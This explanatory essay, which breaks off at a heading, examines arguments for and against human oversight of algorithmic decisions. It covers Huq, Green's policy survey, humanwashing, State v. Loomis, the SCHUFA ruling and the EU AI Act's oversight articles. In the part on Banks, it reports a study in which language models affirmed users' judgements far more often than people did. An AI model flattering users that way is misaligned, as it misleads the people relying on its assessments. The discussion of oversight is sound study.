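No decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the software's design, its training data and what it predicts, and they maintain it. Huq therefore thinks that a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to human judgement after the software has assessed a particular person. Defenders of the right have to explain why the timing of human judgement matters.

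One reason to keep people in charge is answerability. An agency that refuses a family a home owes them a justification. In *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* (2018), Reuben Binns connects this duty to the democratic ideal of public reason, which roughly means justifying power by principles that citizens with different beliefs could all accept. Software cannot owe anyone a justification or deserve blame, so a person must be answerable for the decision.

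These premises show that somebody must answer for the decision, but not that this person must make it. The agency's director could publish the criteria, explain each refusal and take the blame without seeing any application before it was decided. She would have to understand the software, or she would be responsible in name only and the agency would still have a responsibility gap.

Huq goes further and doubts that the state generally owes people reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explaining why, and trial judges reject objections with a single word. He adds that software does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied earlier. That is true of the general criteria, but knowing why a designer included rent arrears in the model does not help a family check whether the agency has recorded its arrears correctly.

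### Judging each person individually

Binns makes a more demanding case in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve *individual justice*. One way to set out the argument is:

1. Each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them.
2. Software that learned from previous cases can assess a new one only by generalising.
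3. Therefore a person has to assess it.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that predictive algorithms conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

The best reply is that people generalise too. A bail judge who distrusts defendants with out-of-state addresses is generalising as an algorithm does, but from worse statistics. Huq points out that software can use evidence about the individual and that an official may rely on generalisations, so the argument depends on a sharper distinction between software and officials than exists.

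Huq accepts that the kind of evidence can matter when the state assigns blame. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Only the friend's belief passes Nozick's test for knowledge, because only the friend would have noticed another colour. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions but worse for establishing what somebody did, because people have less reason to behave well if the state punishes them on the basis of statistics about others. He regards this as a problem for the state rather than for the individual.

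If a court punishes someone because most people like her are guilty, she surely has a complaint of her own. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, and that a fairer or more accurate tool would not fix this. She relies on negative retributivism, the view that courts may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. But a judge who lengthened a sentence because of his own hunch about the future would violate the same right, so her argument rules out predictions as a reason for punishment whether a person or a machine makes them.

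Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry instead that software that makes decisions about people relies too much on what it can count, which changes the nature of the decision, and that it is not ready to handle the emotional and moral considerations involved. They also acknowledge that humans often review algorithmic output badly, so adding a reviewer alone would not solve the problem.

### Mercy and dignity

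An applicant might also want a human decision because she hopes for mercy, meaning leniency to which she has no right. Huq replies that something officials may freely withhold is a poor basis for a right. The legal scholar Dan Markel, quoted in Hessick (2026), made the deeper objection that if everyone is entitled to the same liberties, it is hard to justify mercy for some offenders and not others. Where there is a good reason for leniency, such as a less serious crime, granting it is part of justice rather than mercy.

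Binns sees a similar tension between individual justice and consistency, and he warns that human judgement may be distributed unequally. In the housing agency, one family's official might have an hour for the file, while another family's official might have four minutes.

A separate argument, based on dignity, is that a decision with grave effects should come from someone who can recognise the person affected as a fellow human being, and that software cannot do this. Some opponents of autonomous weapons make this argument about killing, saying that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

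Huq answers that facing an official is often undignified. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may go through an applicant's failings in a few minutes and take a dislike to her. Huq thinks an impersonal machine could be easier to bear, and cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. His answer doesn't refute the dignity argument for people who feel degraded by a machine's decision, but it suggests that the agency should ask applicants whether they prefer a person or a machine.

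### A chance to object

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor knew facts that the system lacked, and she needed someone to listen to them. An appeal would have given her that, so this argument does not require a person to make the first decision.

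Huq opposes even a general right of appeal to a human. He says it could be "undue process", a safeguard that makes the system worse for the people it should protect. The people who appeal may be those with money, education or persistence rather than those with good cases. In his Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that most of the parents who contest their children's grades are wealthy and that the low grades were right. If officials give in, more grades are wrong.

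Suppose, for example, that 2,000 families refused by the imaginary agency appeal, and the software was wrong about 300 of them. An official corrects 80 per cent of those mistakes, or 240, but wrongly accepts 15 per cent of the other 1,700 families, or 255, so appeals add 15 errors overall. If she wrongly accepted only 5 per cent, or 85, appeals would remove 155 errors. As with the bail overrides, appeals improve accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right. They could still be worthwhile below that threshold if refusing an eligible family is worse than housing an ineligible one. That is plausible here, although if homes are scarce, housing an ineligible family deprives another family of a home.

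Huq has some evidence that human discretion can do harm. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The sentencing record is weaker evidence about accuracy, because differences between judges do not show which judges were wrong.

He also argues that appeals are pointless where the law fixes in advance which facts count. If the rule is an income limit, unusual personal circumstances don't affect the result, but an error in the recorded income still can. An official can check a payslip fairly reliably, so an appeal limited to errors of fact should pass Huq's own test, and it would have helped Taylor. His stronger point is that a successful appeal corrects one family's record but may not fix the cause of the error. The agency should treat appeals as evidence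 of possible faults in the system and fix the data for everyone.

### Keeping the law open to change

Another argument for human control is based on democratic legitimacy. The public should be able to change how the state uses its power, but software needs a fully specified goal before it can start. People who apply the law can leave some of its aims open and adapt them as society changes. Huq grants that this flexibility can be valuable, and that automation may increase the power of governments and large companies, which have the data and computers it needs.

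He doubts that an individual right would help much, since applicants with separate cases are in a poor position to challenge a government. A legislature or an independent board could also revise the rules without a person deciding each application. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes public review and approval before an agency adopts an algorithm. The officials who decide cases are usually unelected, so their discretion is not especially democratic either.

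### The freedom not to fire

The case for keeping people in charge is stronger where the state uses force. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume that autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war as well as soldiers or better, and still oppose using them without a person who can intervene in each targeting decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to.
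2. The freedom to hold back is part of human dignity, for the soldier and for the person in his sights, and it keeps war from using all the force the law allows.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria, with no last-minute change of heart.
4. So a person must be able to stop the attack.

The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, a lawful target, but didn't feel like shooting at him because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers.

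Soldiers can also act out of anger or cruelty, which an autonomous weapon does not feel. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument does not depend on soldiers being kind. They value the possibility that a soldier will choose not to shoot, even on a whim. Markel's objection still applies, because another soldier might have shot the man Orwell spared. But an arbitrary reprieve is easier to defend in war, where being a target does not mean that someone deserves to die.

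The two scholars concede that autonomous weapons might be acceptable if they reduced suffering dramatically, but don't say by how much. They also concede that their argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held their fire as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build them.

All of this concerns lawful attacks. A related argument is that people can refuse wrongful orders. A government that wants to do something monstrous normally needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Software blocks only the orders its designers programmed it to block, and the government may control the designers. If a minister ordered the housing agency to reject every family from one ethnic group and software decided the cases, a programmer might be able to make the change in an afternoon. The order would be much harder to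 carry out quietly if 200 officials decided the cases.

Many officials in history have obeyed, so this protection is unreliable. A rule requiring several officials to approve and publish any change to the software could also provide some of it without a human deciding every case. However, a minister can replace five people more easily than 200. Huq similarly suggests that if full automation made armed drone strikes much cheaper, there might be an obligation to keep a person in the loop simply to slow them down, provided this did not seriously hurt the war effort.

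### When the software fails everywhere at once

Human control might also be worth some loss of accuracy as insurance against a program's failures. A faulty program can make the same mistake in every similar case on the same day, whereas different officials make different mistakes. A program with a good record may also be less reliable in new conditions, such as when a new kind of employment contract appears. People who decide cases might notice the change.

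Suppose a faulty update would wrongly refuse 10,000 families before anyone noticed, while officials deciding each case would notice after 100. The officials would prevent 9,900 errors in such a failure, but in normal times they would make 600 more errors a year than the machine. They would be worth having only if such a failure happened more often than about once every 16 years.

This comparison leaves out the option of having inspectors check only a random sample each week, with the power to suspend the software. They might catch the fault after 1,000 wrongful refusals. Having officials decide every case would then prevent only 900 more wrongful refusals than sampling, so the failure would have to recur about every 18 months to justify using them. The figures are also too favourable to the officials, who might not notice the fault. In medical trials, many physicians followed flawed advice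 when it appeared on the screen.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet industry performance standards. He also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality, but says scholars still have to work out what that involves.

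On this view, Taylor's complaint depends on whether the system that assessed her was flawed, not simply on whether it was wrong about her. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions. A legal system that uses this standard accepts those convictions in advance. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because a convicted person can usually appeal. Even a well-calibrated system could get Taylor's record wrong, and she would still want somebody to correct the error.

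The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. That fits the limits Huq places on automation. He opposes machine decisions where the state lacks good data, where it has no sound measure of what it wants to predict, or where the decision involves ethical judgement. Many questions that courts decide are partly ethical, so he would leave much of the law to people. The dispute is mostly about high-volume predictions used in areas such as bail, parole and eligibility for benefits. Even there, someone may have to judge whether a tenant had a good excuse for missing the rent.

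### What people say they prefer

Survey evidence on this question is weak. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which most patients preferred in-person treatment by a doctor to virtual care. But virtual care can include a video call with a human doctor, so the answers may reflect views about remote care more than views about machines. He also cites a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues in which some participants thought that "the very idea of an algorithmic system making an important decision" from past data was unfair.

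When people tell a survey that they prefer a human decision, their answers don't show how many extra errors they would accept. Psychologists call reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms people *algorithm aversion*. Some people want to keep control, while others wrongly believe that human experts know something the algorithm cannot, or forgive a person's mistake more easily than a machine's. A preference based on a false belief about accuracy is a poor reason to accept more errors. A useful survey would tell people the error rates of both the human and the algorithm before asking which should decide.

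Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision-maker is partly aesthetic and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review also suggests that preferences may change. Even if they do, a government has to deal with the preferences people have now, as Flint's government did.

### Who pays for 600 errors

Human control at the housing agency leaves 400 more eligible families without a home each year. The principle benefits everyone, including people who will never apply for housing, but the harm falls on a few families. A defender of the principle should be able to justify that harm to them, which is much harder if a less harmful arrangement would have served the same principle.

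| Argument | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Answerability | A named official who understands the software, explains refusals and takes the blame |
| The chance to object | An appeal to a person with power to change the result |
| Democratic legitimacy | Public approval of the system and a way to revise it |
| Insurance against large failures | Regular checks and the power to suspend the software |
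| Refusing wrongful orders | Many people whose cooperation the order needs |
| Dignity | A human decision for each person who wants one |
| Individual justice | A human decision in every case |
| Sparing lawful targets | A person who can stop each attack |

The first four reasons could not justify the 600 errors unless large failures were very frequent, which is unlikely. Wrongful orders are a better reason, but mainly for police, prisons and armies, where one order can do irreversible harm. A housing agency could get much of the same protection by publishing changes to its software. Individual justice could be reason enough to accept the errors if the decisions depended on moral judgement or on facts no one could list in advance, as when a court decides where a child should live. It is a much weaker reason when the main question is whether a family's income is below a limit.

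The remaining reason is dignity, which the agency could respect by letting applicants choose whether a person or the software decides their case. Averaged over all 100,000 applicants, human decisions add a 1 in 250 chance of a wrongful refusal. An applicant who knows this and still chooses a person would bear most of the added risk herself. Others would bear the rest, because officials would also accept more ineligible families, some of whom would take homes that would otherwise have gone to people who chose the software.

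## A survey of 41 oversight policies and the charge that they legitimize flawed algorithms

Many governments have policies that call for a person to be involved when software informs an official decision. In 2022 Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published a survey of 41 such policies. He concluded that they offer little protection and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

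*Human oversight* is the general legal term for people monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system in use. Green uses it more narrowly to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. This includes a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, but not a city council voting on whether to buy the software.

### The 41 documents

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic and news coverage of AI regulation. He also looked for documents about two controversial kinds of American software: tools that score defendants on their risk of reoffending, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. He kept every document that gave official rules or guidance on how people should oversee an algorithm,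 then grouped them by the main principle each one emphasised, using categories taken from the documents' own wording.

| Approach, from least to most stringent | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation |
| Require human discretion | 14: one law, three pieces of guidance and ten documents about the two kinds of software | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact |
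| Require "meaningful" human input | 7: two laws or bills and five pieces of guidance | Washington State's law requiring meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition |

Lawmakers used the least stringent approach most often. Many countries outside Europe, including Kenya and Argentina, followed the European wording. Twelve of the laws and bills in this group let people ask for a human to review an automated decision after it is made.

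The seven documents in the strictest group broadly call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. None defines "meaningful" precisely.

These counts describe Green's collection rather than the world's laws. Ten of the documents came from a source he chose because it was controversial. But the same wording is still spreading. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes newer American bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI or require a human to be the "final" decision-maker.

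### Green's argument

His case against these policies has five steps:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will correct errors and bias and make exceptions where necessary.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore leaves much of the harm in place, while reassuring lawmakers and the public that the algorithm is safe to use.
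4. When something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame for a system that managers and vendors chose.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard.

### Can people do the checking?

Read literally, a ban on solely automated decisions requires little checking, because an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. The ban also has no effect on most of the controversial systems, because courts and welfare agencies usually leave the final decision to a person already. The right to ask for a review helps only people who use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

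Discretion gives the reviewer more power, but Green cites evidence that people often use discretion badly. London police testing live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

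Software can also influence people who don't defer to it. In simulated cases, seeing a risk score made judges, law students and members of the public give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A judge could therefore reject the score and still think less about the defendant's children than if she had never seen it.

The stricter requirements do not reliably fix this. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, as medical research also found. In one study, seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green thinks the deeper problem is that organisations adopt automation because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983.

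This problem is less serious when staff have information the software lacks, as the stronger bail judges apparently did. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which workers overrode many of its errors. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that people usually cannot oversee algorithms reliably than the claim that they never can, which is still enough to undermine a policy that assumes they will succeed.

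### Advice that favoured men

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much to repay from an investment they had made with borrowed money. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well at each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

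The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without software, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, and with the generic version they favoured men. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one, so the warning apparently did not make them more sceptical of the discriminatory advice.

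The professionals did not trust the software much. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. They rejected many useful predictions, yet the software still changed whom they discriminated against. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

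The result supports Green's focus on which software an agency adopts. Replacing the generic version with the fair one removed the gender discrimination that the professionals' review had failed to remove. However, the fair version did not reduce nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups.

The professionals in the experiment were paid for picking strong performers, so it does not show how well people would do if their job were to check for discrimination. Adding up numbers is also a crude substitute for real work. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and monitoring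 outcomes, but the experiment tested neither.

Preparation may help a little. In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Who gets the blame

In Green's example of misplaced blame, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet, according to Green, the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

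Software that is wrong 96 per cent of the time could still be useful. If it suggested 25 suspects, one of them correctly, it could help a detective who checked everyone's alibi. But the other 24 people would depend entirely on that checking, and the department should have found out how reliably the detective checked alibis before using the software. The detective could be at fault for a bad investigation and still be part of a moral crumple zone, if the people who chose the system escape blame.

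Green also points out that an agency can advertise an algorithm as better than people and then defend it by saying that people are in charge. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of software that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public criticized the software, the service described it as merely a second opinion.

This shows that agencies use human oversight to defend algorithms, but not that they would have given up the algorithms without that oversight. A legislature that could not require human oversight might have passed no rule at all. The third step of Green's argument is therefore harder to establish than the second, and his best evidence for it comes from a court.

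### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A judge sentenced him to six years, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The judge had considered a score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years.

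In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed courts to keep using COMPAS within limits. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* explains that judges may use a score to consider alternatives to prison or set the terms of probation, but not to make a sentence longer or shorter. Officials must warn judges that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that studies question whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. The court expected judges to use their discretion to deal with these weaknesses.

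A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be too high, but not whether this defendant's is, or by how much. Green argues that if the court doubted the software's accuracy and fairness, it should have withheld the scores from judges until someone had improved them.

Green also finds the ruling circular. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

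The general rule is more coherent than he allows. A score that is one factor among several can tip a close decision about probation without determining every outcome. His criticism is more convincing when applied to Loomis's own sentence, because no judge can be sure what they would have decided without a score they have already seen. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* would help a little. She wanted judges who consider such scores to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record, which would give a higher court something to examine.

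Here the software's legitimacy did depend on human discretion, because the court made discretion a condition of using it. The vendor, equivant, then publicised the decision in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, which announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing but also quoted the condition that judges use it properly. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), about the same ruling, began with the court's concerns.

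### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this kind of publicity "humanwashing". The term means using phrases such as "human in the loop" mainly to make a system look good, as a polluting company might use "greenwashing" to look environmentally friendly.

They think the word "loop" is part of the problem because it has two meanings. In a robot's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go out to motors, so a person in the loop can change what the robot does. But when someone asks a colleague to keep them "in the loop", they only want information. A company can use the phrase in the second sense and let customers assume the first.

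Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or helps make actual decisions with it. If the person helps make decisions, they would also ask what effect that person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. They would suspect humanwashing if no effect is evident.

Their paper collects no new data and investigates no particular company, so it cannot show how common humanwashing is. A missing study also does not prove that an agency intends to mislead, because it may sincerely believe that its staff catch errors. The questions are still useful, because people affected by the decisions need the checking to work whatever the agency believes.

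### Justify first, then ask the public

Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm has to explain in writing why it is suitable. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its code and training data are open to scrutiny.

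| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People mostly or entirely decide, using software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Software mostly or entirely decides | People mostly or entirely decide, using software only where research shows a benefit |

By these standards, Wisconsin judges should sentence people without COMPAS, because sentencing needs discretion and how the software works is secret. A well-tested program could do most of the work of checking whether a family's income is below a fixed limit.

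If an agency wants people and software to decide together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the software. After the launch, the agency would monitor when those professionals override the software. This testing would quickly expose the problem at the benefits office, where the clerk approves most files unread.

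In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish the plan and respond to comments, as they do with draft regulations.

Green's proposal has two difficulties. First, when the evidence is mixed, Green would leave decisions to people by default, without requiring the same proof that people decide well. In the bail study, most judges did worse than a simple algorithm, so a long delay while an agency gathers evidence could also cause harm. Second, public approval can go wrong, as Flint's rejection of its pipe-finding software showed. Green could reply that residents have a right to make that choice, but having that right would not make the pipes safer.

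### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree in *Humans in the Loop* that adding a person often fails. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they insert a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the strengths of both would add up. The three law professors recommend regulating the whole system of people and software instead.

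*Humans in the Loop* pays more attention than Green does to why the person is there. It lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors and acting as a backstop when the system fails. Preserving a worker's job is another possible purpose, and the Social Science Research Council calls America's human-in-the-loop provisions a hard-won victory. A rule meant to protect jobs could succeed even if the worker never improved the software's accuracy.

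This is a good reply to anyone who judges all oversight by accuracy. But a government whose reviewers miss every error could also use it as an excuse, claiming afterwards that the reviewers were there for some other reason. To prevent this, the law should state the reviewers' role in advance.

The legal scholar Johann Laux also considers roles, distinguishing people who help make a decision from people who only correct it, because each group needs different support. He also proposes six principles, based on democratic theory, for building distrust into oversight. Democracies require officials to give reasons and let courts review what they do, rather than relying on them to be competent and honest. An agency could similarly have someone else recheck a sample of the approvals and overrides made by the people overseeing its AI. These rechecks would continue while the software is in use, whereas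 Green's main check comes before then.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships between people as much as on one person's relationship with a machine. Professionals learn to recognise a strange result partly by discussing cases with colleagues. Software that sounds certain may discourage these discussions, and chatbots often agree too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. She also wants the professionals who use a system to work with its developers, who may not understand how a court or hospital operates.

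Banks's account helps explain why the same software might be safer in one office than another, and why a laboratory test of people working alone could be misleading. But colleagues can also reinforce one another's mistakes, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Her essay does not test whether closer relationships lead people to catch more errors, so an agency that relied on those relationships would still need the kind of evidence Green asks for.

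### All oversight, or only untested oversight?

Green's evidence about human error counts against *untested* oversight. He says that governments should not simply remove people and let algorithms run alone, and his proposal allows human review wherever experiments show that it works.

Himmelreich (2026) goes further in *Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. This could work for software already shown to be accurate and fair. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, professionals who committed to deferring to the generic AI would have earned more money by discriminating more.

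One part of Green's argument would apply even if a test showed that the human reviewers were excellent. They might catch every false match from a police camera, but they could not make it acceptable for the police to track everyone who attends a protest. They might also make the system harder to oppose by making it more accurate. This is a reason not to use human review to justify such a system. Reviewers are still worth keeping while the system is running, because they would spare some people a wrongful arrest.

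A reviewer whose job is to catch rare failures is harder to test, because on most days there are none. An agency can still simulate a failure, for example by feeding the system a batch of corrupted records without warning the staff, and measure how long they take to stop the system. Until it does, it has little basis for telling the public that the reviewer protects them.

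## European and British law on effective oversight

Green pointed out that an agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. European and British law now addresses this in several ways. The EU's highest court has ruled on scores that others follow when making decisions, the EU's AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, and a British statute requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

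### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

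The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

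In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that when the credit agency SCHUFA automatically calculates a person's credit score, it makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if its client "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. Under that reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps by requiring that at least one person both understands the system and bears responsibility for its outcomes.

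The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, but its ruling did not ban credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute validly authorised SCHUFA's scores, which that court seriously doubted.

After this ruling, an employee's signature matters less than how strongly the score determines the outcome, which a court can estimate from the bank's records. But those records can be ambiguous. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have read every file and found good reason to make 20 exceptions, or read only the files of 20 applicants who complained. The judgment also does not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

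### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

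- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The list requires much more than a person's presence. An overseer who has an override button but does not know when to press it would not satisfy it, nor would an expert whose objections have no effect on the software. The words "safe state" also matter, because stopping a system can do harm. If an employer halts software that screens job applicants, someone has to make sure that applicants it has not yet assessed are not rejected by default.

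The item on automation bias is the weakest. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness does not reliably protect them from it.

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each person misses one false match in ten, two people judging independently will both miss only one in a hundred, but they will still miss one in ten if the second trusts the first. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so their independence depends mostly on how they work. Lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate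 for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

The Act combines human oversight with other requirements for providers, including rules on accuracy and data quality. Article 14 describes oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. This partly answers Green's objection that governments use human review to excuse bad software.

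### What the deployer has to add

Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts separate duties on deployers because a provider cannot ensure that a customer's staff have time to read its warnings. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

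Under the AI Act, a provider could comply with Article 14 while an understaffed deployer broke Article 26, which requires deployers to give human overseers the necessary "support". But understaffing would break Article 26 only if "support" includes time, and the article sets neither a minimum time per case nor a maximum caseload. The American exemption for clinical software has no equivalent duty.

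McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies how to comply with the rule, how to enforce it or who the overseer should be. That is a little unfair, since Article 26 lists the qualities an overseer needs, though it gives no way to measure them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them that summer. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies were behind schedule with the technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

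Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button and that staff attended a course, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they press the button at the right moments.

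### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

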